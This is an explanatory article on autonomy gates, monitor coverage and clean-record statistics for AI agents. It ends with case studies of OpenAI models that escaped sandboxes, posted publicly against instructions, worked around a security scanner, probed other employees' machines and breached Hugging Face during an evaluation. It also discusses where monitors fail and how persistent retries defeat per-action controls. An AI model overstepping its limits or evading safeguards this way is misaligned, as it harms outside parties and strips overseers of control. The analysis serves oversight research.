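# Control coverage and autonomy gates for AI agents

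## What autonomy gates and control coverage are

An autonomy gate is a rule that lets an AI agent act with less human supervision only when stated conditions hold. An agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools, accounts or machines rather than only producing text. Gates govern decisions such as whether a coding agent may run commands without asking, a medical system may renew prescriptions, or a car may drive with nobody behind the wheel. A gate's conditions can include a required level of control coverage, which is the share of an agent's activity that a given safeguard reaches.

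An online shop might use an agent to handle refund requests. The agent reads the customer's message, looks up the order and drafts a refund, then an employee checks the draft and sends the money. This is prior approval, meaning a person reviews the action before it takes effect. After some months, the shop wants the agent to send refunds of up to £50 itself, with an employee checking a sample of them the next morning. That would be after-the-fact review. The change would raise the agent's autonomy level, which is how much it may do without a person's approval, even if its software stays the same.

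The autonomy gate is the point at which the shop decides whether to give the agent more autonomy. Suppose the manager writes down in advance that the agent must first draft 250 refunds in a row without an error, and that a monitor must read at least 99% of its actions. Each of these is a gate criterion, a single condition with its own measure, threshold and required evidence. The monitor is a control, a safeguard outside the agent's own judgement that prevents, detects, stops or reverses an unwanted action. A hard £50 limit in the payment system and a routine for recalling money sent by mistake are also controls. An instruction telling the agent to be careful is not a control, because it works only through the agent's judgement.

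Three figures describe how well the monitor works. Its control coverage is the share of the agent's actions that it reads. Its recall is the share it catches of the bad refunds among those actions. Time to response is the time from a bad refund to an intervention that can still limit the loss, such as cancelling the payment before it settles.

Before opening the gate, the shop might run a replay test, putting the refunds that went wrong last year through the new safeguards and counting how many they would have caught. Such a test covers only the kinds of failure the shop already knows about. The shop might also write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. A waiver would be the manager letting the agent through after 240 clean drafts because the Christmas rush is coming. A withdrawal would be the shop going back to approving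 every payment after the agent later refunds one order forty times.

### Capability, permission and autonomy

Suppose an agent with a shop's payment credentials is able to refund £10,000. The shop permits it to refund up to £200, and up to £50 without asking anyone. The agent's capability is £10,000, its permission is £200 and its autonomy is £50. An autonomy gate changes the autonomy limit, and the evidence for changing it is easily confused with evidence about capability or permission.

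Capability is a property of the system, while permission depends on where the system works and who oversees it. *ARC* (2026), a paper on robot governance, gives the example of a machine that can run a warehouse on its own but is not thereby authorized to work the same way in a care home. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) scores what an agent can do and what it may do on separate scales. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) adds that an agent does not gain authority to act by having a tool or being given a role in a prompt.

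In practice, the permissions are part of the harness, the software around the model that runs its tools and enforces its limits. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026), a review of how developers build such systems, treats the level of autonomy as a harness setting that an operator can adjust for each task, tool or organisation. The review describes prior approval, after-the-fact review and escalation triggers. With escalation triggers, the agent works alone until a risk signal appears (an irreversible operation, sensitive data, low confidence), then stops to ask.

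The distinction also affects the choice of remedy. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, an entry in a widely used list of security risks for language-model applications, traces damaging actions to excessive functionality, excessive permissions or excessive autonomy. For the refund agent, each cause has a different remedy. The shop can remove a bulk-refund function the agent never needed, lower the limit on its credentials, or restore employee approval of refunds. A gate that covers only employee approval does not address the other two causes.

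### Five roles for the user

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) argue that autonomy is a design decision developers can make separately from capability. They define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement, where the user may be a person or another AI agent. A very capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before each action. They also distinguish autonomy from agency, the capacity to act intentionally, which depends partly on the agent's tools. A background process that runs unwatched all day but can call only a calculator has considerable autonomy and little agency.

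Their scale has five levels, which they name after the role left to the user. The last column below applies them to the shop.

| Level | User's role | Division of work | Control the level requires | The refund agent at this level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and directs; the agent helps on request | The user calls on the agent or approves before it acts | An employee works the queue and asks the agent to look up orders |
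| 2 | Collaborator | Both plan and work; the user can take over at any time | Transfer of control in both directions, and a shared view of progress | Employee and agent split the queue and swap cases |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does most tasks, and seeks the user's expertise and preferences | A channel for detailed feedback, beyond yes or no | The agent works the queue and asks how to treat an unusual claim |
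| 4 | Approver | The agent turns to the user only for obstacles and consequential actions | Approval for consequential actions, on conditions the user can set | The agent works the queue; an employee approves refunds above a set limit |
| 5 | Observer | The agent does everything; the user can read the logs | An emergency off switch | The agent sends every refund |

Feng and colleagues do not claim that agents at higher levels are better. At level 4, they worry that users will approve actions without looking, and that a misaligned agent (one whose aims conflict with its user's) could exploit this to gain more freedom. They think the risks of level 5 may outweigh the benefits in most cases, with possible exceptions for closed test environments and for tasks where human intervention makes the result worse. They also warn against relying too much on the distinction between the two levels, because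 the risk of an agent that can earn money by itself once a user clicks "approve" is close to that of an agent that needs no click.

The scale is coarse for a gate. The shop's agent already plans its own work while an employee only approves it, so raising the limit for unapproved refunds from nothing to £50 leaves the agent at level 4, even though it puts much more money at risk.

Feng and colleagues propose using the scale to issue autonomy certificates. A certificate would be a digital document that sets the highest level at which an agent may operate, given its technical specification (model, prompts, tools) and environment. The issuer would be a third party, perhaps a government body such as the UK AI Security Institute, a nonprofit such as METR, which evaluates AI models, or a company. The developer would submit a working agent and an autonomy case, which is an evidence-based argument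 that the agent behaves at a given level and no higher. The issuer would then run private tests and either grant the certificate or ask for a revised agent or case. A new tool or environment could invalidate the certificate, and the developer would then repeat the procedure, more quickly if the change was small. The certificate would establish how much the agent does alone, but a safety case, which the autonomy case can support, would still be needed to show that what the agent does is safe.

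How an issuer would measure the level is less settled. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and benchmarks, notes that most evaluations of autonomy still rely on tests of capability. Feng and colleagues instead suggest an "assisted evaluation", in which the agent attempts a set of tasks with no help, then with approvals only, then with consultation, and so on, until it reaches a required success rate. The least involvement it needs to reach that rate determines its level, so capability still affects the result. An agent that fails alone because it is weak and an agent that stops because its developers told it to ask can receive the same level, although a better model would change only the first result.

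### The parts of a gate

A complete gate has seven parts: scope, measure, threshold, evidence, decider, withdrawal rule and waiver rule. The shop's manager has so far written down only two of these, the measure and the threshold, for each of two criteria.

A gate's scope sets what the agent may do if it passes. For the shop, this might be refunds of up to £50, to the card that paid for the order, by the current version of the agent, in the returns queue. A narrow scope limits the permission to what the evidence supports. In *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, Taneja and Weber (2026) describe a gate made by their own company, Pheo Inc. It keeps a separate record for each kind of action on each resource, so clean file edits don't count towards permission to run shell commands. They reason that a clean record does not make an unrecoverable action recoverable, so the gate never lets 13 of its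 33 classes of action run unattended, including destructive commands, access to credentials and changes to live systems.

The measure is the quantity being assessed, and defining it takes most of the work. The manager has to decide whether a refund that is off by a penny counts as an error, and whether a polite but wrong explanation to the customer does. *ARC* proposes hours of supervised operation, the rate at which people had to intervene, and the integrity of the robot's fallback behaviour as measures. The threshold is the value the measure must reach. *ARC* says the threshold should be harder to meet as autonomy rises, because a more autonomous system can do harm for longer, or on a larger scale, before anyone steps in.

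Evidence means the data that would show that the threshold has been reached, including how many cases there are, what period they come from, which version of the agent handled them, and who collected them. An error rate can come from an employee's corrections, a vendor's benchmark or an outside audit, and these sources do not deserve equal trust. The decider is the person or body that looks at the evidence and says yes or no. At the shop, this is a manager who is also responsible for staff costs. Under the certificates of Feng and colleagues, it would be an outside organisation.

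A withdrawal rule specifies which events end the agent's autonomy, who must act on them and how fast, and what the agent must show to regain it. The rule should cover criteria that are no longer met as well as incidents. If the monitor's coverage falls to 90% in March, the condition that justified the gate in January no longer holds, even if no customer has complained. A waiver rule specifies who may let the agent pass the gate without meeting a criterion, for how long, and with what substitute safeguard. Without such a rule, managers will probably make exceptions anyway, and nobody will be able to count them afterwards.

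### What coverage is a share of

Control coverage is the fraction of all in-scope activity, logged or not, that a control reached while it was working. This can be smaller than the fraction it was configured to reach. The total amount of activity has to come from a source other than the monitor, such as a bank's own record of payments, because a monitor's log is a poor guide to what the monitor missed. Shah and Flynn (2026), in *Securing the future of AI agents*, a June 2026 post from Google DeepMind, list coverage (the fraction of traffic monitored), recall (the fraction of misaligned behaviours caught) and time to response as the measures the company uses to judge its controls on internal agents.

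"Traffic" can be measured in several units, and the choice matters. Suppose the shop now runs ten agents, which in one week take 100,000 actions in 2,000 sessions and move £500,000. The monitor reads everything that nine of them do. The tenth agent sends its refunds through an older payment system that the monitor isn't connected to. This agent takes only 1,000 of the actions, in 100 of the sessions, but it handles the large refunds and moves £200,000 of the money.

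| Unit | Reached by the monitor | Total | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | 99,000 | 100,000 | 99% |
| Sessions | 1,900 | 2,000 | 95% |
| Agents | 9 | 10 | 90% |
| Actions weighted by money moved | £300,000 | £500,000 | 60% |

All four figures are correct. Only the first meets the manager's 99% criterion, so a criterion without a stated unit doesn't really set a threshold. Counting actions also gives great weight to what the agents do most, usually harmless lookups, and anyone judged on the figure could raise it by having the agents do more lookups.

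"Session coverage" is also ambiguous, because it can mean the share of sessions the monitor reads in full or the share it reads at least in part. If the monitor reached all ten agents but missed 1% of actions at random, it would read about 60% of 50-action sessions in full (0.99^50) and some part of practically all of them. The 60% figure is the relevant one where harm comes from a sequence of steps that look harmless individually.

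Weighting by harm comes closest to what the shop cares about, but it is the hardest to do. The shop can easily weight refunds by the amount of money involved, but a leaked address or a deleted file has no such ready scale. Somebody has to choose those weights, so the coverage figure depends on that person's judgement.

### From coverage to harm stopped

Coverage says how much a control sees. The share of unwanted actions it stops depends on two more quantities:

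**share stopped = coverage of unwanted actions × recall × chance of a timely response**

The control must reach the unwanted action and recognise it, and someone or something must then intervene in time. Each factor applies only to what is left after the one before it, so recall is the share of unwanted actions within the control's reach that it detects, and the last factor is the share of detected actions where intervention comes in time. Whether intervention comes in time depends on the action as much as on the monitor. An alert that takes six hours is soon enough for a card refund that settles in two days, but too late for an instant bank transfer.

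Suppose an agent takes 1,000,000 actions, 100 of them harmful. A monitor reads 99.9% of all actions and detects 80% of the harmful ones it reads (its recall), and 90% of detections get a timely response. If the harmful actions are spread evenly, the monitor reads 99.9 of them on average and detects about 80, of which about 72 get a response in time.

Now suppose that half the harmful actions are among the 1,000 the monitor does not read. The monitor reads the other 50 and detects 40, and the shop stops 36. The number of failures that get through rises from 28 to 64. The headline coverage is still 99.9% because it is the share of all actions that the monitor reads, while the formula uses the share of unwanted actions that it reads.

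In the second case, extending coverage would also help more than improving the detector. Raising the detector's recall to 100% would increase the number stopped from 36 to 45. Extending the existing detector to the 1,000 uncovered actions, 0.1% of the total, would increase it to 72.

Some clustering of this kind is likely because actions can escape a monitor by passing through a new tool, an old system or a machine on which the monitor has crashed, and an agent is also more likely to go wrong in these places. An agent trying to avoid detection would produce stronger clustering. The shop can't calculate its coverage of unwanted actions from the monitor's log, but it can estimate it by checking actions the monitor skipped. If employees reviewed a random 100 of the 1,000 unread actions, they would expect to find about five harmful ones in the clustered case, with less than a 1% chance of finding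 none, while in the even case they would almost always find none. They could also feasibly review all 1,000.

### What a clean record can show

The manager's other criterion was 250 refunds without an error. How much that establishes is a matter of arithmetic. Suppose each refund goes wrong with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that n refunds all go right is (1 − p)^n. The higher p is, the more surprising a long clean run becomes, and a common convention is to rule out any value of p that would produce such a run less than 5% of the time. The largest value that survives satisfies

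(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, and ln 0.05 is very nearly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. This means that after n independent trials with no failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is roughly 3/n, a result known as the rule of three.

After 250 clean refunds, the bound on the error rate is 3/250, or 1.2%, so the manager can't rule out an agent that gets one refund in 83 wrong. Lowering the bound to 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean refunds, or about 300 days at 100 a day.

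The rule has a long history in medicine. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons who were reporting no deaths or complications in series of keyhole operations, for series of more than 30 cases. For shorter runs it is better to use the exact formula, which *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives as 1 − 0.05^(1/n). Taneja and Weber apply this formula to the common practice of trusting an agent after ten clean approvals. After ten, the failure rate could still be as high as 25.9%, with 95% confidence. Lowering that upper bound to 5%, 2% or 0.5% takes 59, 149 or 598 clean runs, respectively.

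These percentages are the highest failure rates that the record cannot rule out, not the probability that the next action fails, and the true rate may be far lower. Drug safety guidance prescribes the rule for side effects not seen in any trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes the paradox that such an effect can be given a higher stated frequency than its real one.

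A bound is still useful after a failure, but reaching the same bound takes more trials. *CORE-RL* (2026), a paper on testing systems trained by trial and error, gives the number of trials needed to show a failure rate under 5% with 90% confidence: 45 if none fails, 77 if one does and 105 if two do. For the shop, one error in the 250 would raise the 95% bound from 1.2% to about 1.9%.

The derivation assumes that the trials are independent, the system doesn't change and the mix of tasks stays the same. If 200 of the 250 refunds concern the same lost shipment, the trials aren't independent, because the agent has handled one problem 200 times. Taneja and Weber treat their numbers as a minimum because an agent's repeated actions on one resource resemble each other.

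A system is unchanged if the agent that sends refunds in June has the same model, instructions and tools as it did when it drafted them in March. Strictly, an update resets the count to zero. Methods from research on self-driving cars can partly relax this rule, but they require further assumptions. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes one method that carries a safe record across a software change by assuming the change was an improvement, and another that draws on prior confidence that the software has no faults.

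The mix of tasks can change even when the agent does not, and passing the gate may itself change it. For example, once customers learn that small refunds go through unchecked, more of the claims will be dishonest. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) calculates how much an old record is worth in a new setting. In its numerical example, the new setting is milder, with adverse conditions in 9% of scenarios against 14% before. Even so, adding 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old setting to 200 from the new one raises confidence in the safety claim only from 0.844 to about 0.899, and the gain levels off from there.

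A clean record also depends on somebody noticing failures. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, advises them to ask of any report of "zero events" how thoroughly the researchers looked for events, as well as how many patients they followed and for how long. If checks catch a share r of failures, the bound of 3/n applies only to caught failures, and the bound on all failures is 3/(r × n). With recall of 80%, the shop's 250 clean refunds support a bound of 1.5% instead of 1.2%. If the checks also reach only half of the failures, r falls to 40% and the bound rises to 3%.

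Taneja and Weber raise a related problem with gates that remove the reviewer. The agent's record comes from actions that a person approved, so it bounds the failure rate with review, but the operator needs to know the rate without review. Their own counter partly addresses this by returning to zero whenever the reviewer rejects an action, so bad proposals that the reviewer catches count against the agent. However, a bad proposal that a tired reviewer approves is still recorded as a success.

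Restarting the count also lets unreliable agents pass. Taneja and Weber calculate that an agent with a true failure rate of 5% will need 392 approvals on average to get 59 clean ones in a row, and they present this as the scheme's drawback. By the same formula, an agent that fails 10% of the time will pass after about 5,000 on average. If the shop keeps restarting for as long as it takes, any agent that sometimes succeeds will eventually pass, and the 95% confidence that applies to a single run of fixed length no longer holds. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) proposes a stopping rule for testing that continues until the result is good enough. The rule bounds the probability of meeting a new kind of failure, updates the bound as tests come in, and allows deployment once the bound falls below a preset threshold, with a controlled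 risk of stopping too early. It also assumes independent draws from an unchanging set of inputs.

Finally, a low rate per action can still mean many failures in total. An agent whose 30,000 clean trials support a bound of 1 in 10,000 may still produce 100 harmful actions in a million, as in the coverage example above. Testing alone will rarely drive the bound low enough for the full volume of work. Aviation faces the same problem on a larger scale. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) compares perhaps 1,000 test flights before certification with the 100 million to a billion that an aircraft type may fly in its lifetime, and argues that regulators need confidence only in the first six months of a small fleet. If those months pass without failure, they support confidence in the next six months of a larger fleet. The argument requires some prior probability that the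 software contains no faults at all, which has to come from how engineers designed and checked it because flight tests can't supply it. A shop could expand its refund agent's authority in the same way, raising the limit from £50 to £100 and going from one queue to several, but it would need a source other than the agent's clean record for its initial confidence.

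## How OpenAI paused and restored access to a long-running model

In 2026 OpenAI gave some of its staff a new model that could work alone for very long periods. It paused their access after the model took unwanted actions, then restored it after changing the model and its safeguards. The decision to restore access served as an autonomy gate, and OpenAI has published part of the evidence for that decision. The company already had a system for monitoring its internal agents, described in March.

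### Monitoring coding agents after each session

OpenAI's internal coding agents can use some company systems and inspect the code and documentation of the safeguards around them. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) reports that after a session ends, a monitor built on GPT-5.4 Thinking reads the whole record: messages, tool calls, tool results and the agent's chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes as it works. Within 30 minutes of the end of the session, the monitor gives anything suspicious a category and a severity level and alerts staff. Members of two teams, Safety Oversight and Security Incident Response and Investigation, review the escalated cases, and staff see only the sessions that look problematic.

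OpenAI put the share of its internal coding agents' traffic outside this coverage at less than 0.1%, mainly in bespoke or local setups. The figure excludes agents that customers run. Tarre doesn't specify how traffic is measured, which could be by sessions, actions or volume of text.

Over five months the system monitored tens of millions of trajectories, each the full sequence of steps an agent takes on a task. About 1,000 conversations set off moderate alerts, many of them because staff were deliberately testing the system. No real conversation reached the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for serious misalignment such as coherent scheming. If traffic means trajectories and there were 10 million of them, the uncovered 0.1% would be 10,000 trajectories, with about one moderate case at the monitored rate. The number would be higher if unwanted actions are more common in unmonitored traffic,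 as in the earlier coverage example.

A bigger gap in the March account is recall, since OpenAI acknowledged that it could not yet confidently measure how many real cases the monitor misses. It reported that the monitor had flagged every interaction that employees reported separately. It also reported a perfect score on a test in which an agent tries to sabotage code, but conceded that this test is easier than real work in several respects. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the research organisation GovAI, includes the objection that agreement with employees means little if they notice only obvious misbehaviour. GovAI wants companies to publish the share of synthetic attacks (invented transcripts of harmful behaviour) that reach a human reviewer, because later filters can discard a transcript that the monitor has flagged. It also wants them to publish the share that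 reviewers escalate and the delay between an attack and its detection.

The delay depends on how long a session lasts, since the 30 minutes start only when the session ends. If an agent makes a mistake during a ten-minute task, the monitor will assess it within about 40 minutes. If the agent makes the mistake in the first hour of a three-day task, the assessment may come almost three days later.

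### What the long-running model did

In May 2026, OpenAI announced that the new model, a general-purpose system, had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. The company described the model's failures in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, a post published on 20 July 2026. Earlier models would stop and return to the user when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying and sometimes looked for ways to act outside its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. OpenAI's pre-deployment tests had not captured this behaviour.

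One incident happened during an internal evaluation based on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told the model to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service. The model instead followed the contest's instructions, which ask entrants to submit results publicly on the code-sharing site GitHub. It spent about an hour finding a vulnerability in the sandbox and then published its submission.

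OpenAI quickly closed the submission, removing it from the contest, but other contestants had already seen the method. Six later record submissions cite it, including one by Claude Opus 4.7, an Anthropic model that another company was evaluating on the same contest.

In another case, the model was working on a problem when it found that other systems had privately submitted successful solutions. It tried to recover those solutions from the system that ran the evaluation. When a security scanner blocked its first attempt, the model worked around the scanner, stating its intent to do so in both its comments to the user and its reasoning.

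OpenAI paused internal deployment because of incidents like these. It has not published how many there were, how many employees had access, or how much time passed between the first incident and the pause.

### Single actions and whole sequences

Many controls on AI agents check one action at a time, blocking forbidden actions, allowing harmless ones and referring sensitive ones to the user. This works when a single step causes the harm, such as deleting a database, but less well when the harm comes from several steps combined.

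Suppose the refund agent from the previous section asks to refund a £600 order and an employee refuses. The agent then sends the customer twelve refunds of £50, each within its limit for unapproved payments. Checking each payment separately would reveal nothing wrong, but someone reading the whole session would see a refusal followed by payments that add up to the refused amount. The shop could add a rule that totals refunds for each order, but it would have to anticipate every such combination.

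An agent is more likely to get past a control if it keeps trying. If a control blocks 95% of attempts and an agent makes 50 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%. An agent that stops after one attempt has a 5% chance. A control that was adequate for an older model can therefore be inadequate for a more persistent one. Monitoring the whole sequence of attempts helps, because dozens of blocked attempts are strong evidence of what the agent is trying to do.

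In the July post, OpenAI similarly argues that a safeguard for long tasks must also assess what outcome a series of actions is working toward. The March monitor could already do some of this because it read complete conversations. According to Tarre, OpenAI described one case in which an agent that had been refused access tried several ways around the restriction, in steps that did not look obviously wrong individually, before switching to a permitted approach. OpenAI found that its own instructions to the agent had encouraged this and rewrote them, which made similar incidents rarer but did not end them. However, the March monitor read the sequence only after the session had ended, and a long-running model can do a lot of damage before then.

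Reading a whole sequence also helps less if the agent's reasoning is hard to follow. The scanner case was unusually easy to interpret because the model explained what it was doing. A later model, GPT-6 Astra, may be harder to interpret. The Stack's *Chief Scientist warns over "unchecked alien intelligence"* quotes documentation in which OpenAI reports a substantial decrease in how well monitors can use that model's chain of thought.

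### Four changes before access returned

OpenAI made four changes during the pause. It turned the observed failures into new adversarial evaluations, and found that models which did better on these also behaved more safely in actual use. It trained the model further, partly because its models had become worse at retaining instructions during long runs. It built a monitor that follows a trajectory as it develops and can pause the session. It also gave users better ways to inspect long sessions, the actions taken in them and the monitor's interventions.

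The new monitor and the tools for users are controls. The extra training relies on the agent's own judgement, so it should reduce the number of unwanted actions but doesn't stop any that the agent still attempts. The evaluations don't stop actions themselves, but their results can give OpenAI a reason to keep a gate closed.

When the monitor pauses a session, it alerts the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false. This makes the response much faster. It also gives the decision to the person who asked for the work, whereas the March system sent its alerts to specialist teams. The user probably understands the task best, but also wants it finished. After enough false alarms, a user may start to let sessions continue without checking them, as Feng and colleagues fear users will do with agents that ask for approval.

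OpenAI says it made the first version of the safeguards deliberately conservative and has since tuned them to interrupt less often, without weakening them. It doesn't report the false-alarm rate before or after the tuning, or any figure showing that recall stayed the same. Strictly speaking, the tuned version would need a new replay test.

### The gate for restoring access

To test the new monitoring system, OpenAI replayed a "small set" of internal environments in which the model had previously pursued unwanted actions. The new safeguards caught considerably more of these actions, and OpenAI classed every miss as low severity. It then concluded that it could restore limited internal access. By 20 July this access had been in place for several weeks, and OpenAI reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards in that time.

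The table sets this decision against the seven parts of a complete gate.

| Part of the gate | What OpenAI published | What it left out |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Limited internal access to models that can work on long tasks | Number of users, permitted tasks, systems within the agent's reach |
| Measure | Unwanted actions caught, and severity of those missed | Definitions of an unwanted action and of each severity level |
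| Threshold | None | Whether a required result existed before the test |
| Evidence | A replay of a small set of past environments | Number of environments, runs and unwanted actions; recall |
| Decider | OpenAI | The person or team, and any independent reviewer |
| Withdrawal rule | An intention to pause or roll back when needed | The events that would trigger a pause |
| Waiver rule | None | Whether anyone could restore access after a failed test |

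OpenAI may have settled some of these points internally, but outsiders can't tell, and the missing numbers greatly affect what can be concluded from the replay. If the replay contained ten serious unwanted actions and the safeguards caught them all, the formula used earlier for clean records shows that the true miss rate for serious actions could still be as high as 26%, with 95% confidence. With 30 serious actions, all caught, the bound would be 9.5%. If the replay contained no serious actions, every miss would be low in severity, however poor the monitor was.

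"Considerably more" also needs a baseline, since it could describe an increase from 2 catches in 20 to 10, or from 12 to 19. The way OpenAI chose the environments could also exaggerate the improvement. For example, suppose a monitor catches half of all unwanted actions at random. If engineers select 20 actions it missed and rerun those situations with the same monitor, it will catch about 10, which looks like an improvement from zero even though the monitor hasn't changed. Testing the old and new safeguards on the same fresh runs would avoid this problem.

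Without a threshold set beforehand, OpenAI could have used almost any improvement to justify restoring access. A public threshold would have let readers see whether the safeguards met a standard set in advance or whether OpenAI judged the result good enough after seeing it.

The severity ratings matter most because the safeguards did miss some actions. OpenAI gives three examples of misses that it rated low:

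- The model started a second coding-agent session with a permissive setting that it did not need.
- It explored other live machines in its owner's area without good reason and tried, unsuccessfully, to enter machines belonging to other employees.
- It issued a command to end every process it was allowed to end on its machine, but the command timed out before it ran.

In the last two examples, the harm was small at least partly because something other than the monitor stopped the action. Both would rate low based on what happened, but could rate higher based on what the model attempted, especially in the case of the other employees' machines. OpenAI has not published which basis it used or who made the ratings. It later found a related mistake elsewhere. According to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*, an agent's failure to get the information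 it was looking for was taken in some alert reviews as a sign that it had not reached an outside service, when it had.

It is also unclear whether OpenAI tested the safeguards on cases it had used to build them. The company turned observed failures into evaluations and used what it learned to improve the model and its monitoring. It then replayed environments in which the model had failed. If these were the same failures, a good result would show that the engineers had fixed known problems, but not that the safeguards catch new ones. The engineers could have set aside some incidents before starting work and used only those for the final test. With few incidents, that would have left less material to build from, but the result would have been much more informative.

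### What replaying past failures can show

The cases in a replay test come from actual work, so they include combinations of tools, instructions and obstacles that a test designer might not invent. The test also sets a clear minimum, because a safeguard that still misses a serious failure that has already happened is not ready. But a good result covers only known kinds of failure, so a replay is better evidence for keeping a gate closed than for opening it.

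OpenAI notes in a footnote that the model may not attempt the same unwanted action in every replay, because its output is partly random and the reconstructed environment is imperfect. If the model behaves well in a replay, the monitor has nothing to catch, so that run can't be used to measure the monitor's recall. Engineers could instead give the monitor the original transcript, which is certain to contain the unwanted action. That would measure detection more cleanly, but it could not show how the agent reacts when the monitor pauses it. Using both methods, and repeating each live replay many times, would distinguish improvements in the monitor from chance variation between runs.

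Five weeks earlier, OpenAI had published a much more complete account of another kind of replay in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). The method takes real conversations with an old model, removes the last response and has a new model write a replacement. Researchers use the rate of bad responses to predict how often the new model will misbehave after release, then compare the prediction with what happens. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations, and for GPT-5.4 it predicted the rates of 20 kinds of unwanted behaviour. The median error across the study's predictions was a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 might be predicted as 15 or about 7.

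In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues report that they finalised their main GPT-5.4 predictions before inspecting the outcomes, although they had updated the method after the model's release. For 9 of the 20 behaviours, their predictions were no more accurate than assuming that the previous model's rate would continue. The worst error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses a browser tool as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses and found 35.2, about 21 times as many.

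Most of the largest errors came from imperfect reconstruction of the environment. Williams and colleagues calculate that with a perfect reconstruction, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. This suggests that the July caveat about reconstruction matters in practice. An agent's task can involve hundreds of tool calls that depend on files, networks and services which have since changed. Letting an unreleased model act on the live systems instead could cause the harm the test is meant to predict.

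Their solution is to have another model imitate the tools, using the original session, a copy of the code from that time, past tool responses and read-only access to some services. They tried this on about 120,000 trajectories from OpenAI employees' coding agents. When a separate model had to pick the real session out of a pair, it chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the imitating model didn't have those extra resources, the figure was 11.6%.

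This method could not have replaced the July replay. It predicts how often a model misbehaves and does not test whether a monitor catches the misbehaviour. OpenAI says the method can't measure behaviours rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. It also mostly simulates a single response, whereas the long-running model's failures developed over many steps. But OpenAI published the sample sizes and errors, so readers can judge how far to trust the predictions. OpenAI could have reported the July replay in the same way without revealing how any safeguard works.

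### Learning from limited deployment

OpenAI argues more broadly in the July post that no fixed set of tests can anticipate everything a model will do. It therefore recommends starting with limited, monitored use, pausing when problems appear, turning those problems into new tests and safeguards, and only then expanding access. The case supports part of this argument, because the tests before deployment missed the behaviour and OpenAI found it while it could still withdraw access from a limited group of users.

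The argument is weaker where one failure can do lasting harm. Limiting the number of users does not limit what an agent can reach. In the GitHub incident, a model under internal evaluation affected a public contest. The harm was minor, but a leaked password or private document would have been just as hard to take back. Where an action could do lasting harm, a hard block on outside access has to work the first time, because developers can learn from a failure only after the damage is done.

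Learning from deployment also requires someone to act on what the monitors find. OpenAI's report of no serious circumvention covered only the weeks since it restored access, and problems were developing elsewhere in the company. In July, its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during testing. OpenAI later claimed that its production guardrails would have detected the breach. But Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several earlier signs in other test environments that the company missed or failed to act on. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that an internal team saw models reaching the open internet from their sandbox in late May. An alert followed in June, but the evaluation continued.

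## OpenAI's frontier training after the Hugging Face breach

Controlling a model's release is enough only if the model can do little harm before release. That was a fair assumption when models in development produced only text, but training and testing now partly involve running agents. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a scoring system rewards the successful attempts, and the model becomes more likely to repeat whatever it did in them. When the tasks involve tools, each attempt is a session in which an agent runs code, installs software and sometimes uses the internet. Evaluations work in much the same way, except that the model doesn't learn from them.

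An agent in training can have less supervision than one that a customer runs. Nobody approves its actions, its developer is still learning how it behaves, and testers may switch off safeguards to measure its full capabilities. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company manages catastrophic risks, nevertheless applies mainly to externally deployed models. It covers internal models in some cases, for risks that arise when a model circumvents oversight.

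### A breach outside the monitored traffic

In July 2026, agents in one of OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations left their sandbox and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to an internal research model. OpenAI never intended to release this model, so a gate on release would not have applied to it.

In the evaluation, ExploitGym, agents try to exploit flaws in software. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and stuck agents looked for answers outside the sandbox. They reached the internet through an internal service for installing software, exchanged information on an improvised message board, and compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI staff found the activity through a security alert on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the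 intrusion.

OpenAI's misalignment monitors, which read an agent's reasoning and actions for signs of unwanted behaviour, were not running on this evaluation. In March the company said it monitored more than 99.9% of its internal coding agents' traffic, but that figure did not include evaluations. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company had concentrated its monitoring on internal use and frontier training runs because it considered these the riskiest workloads.

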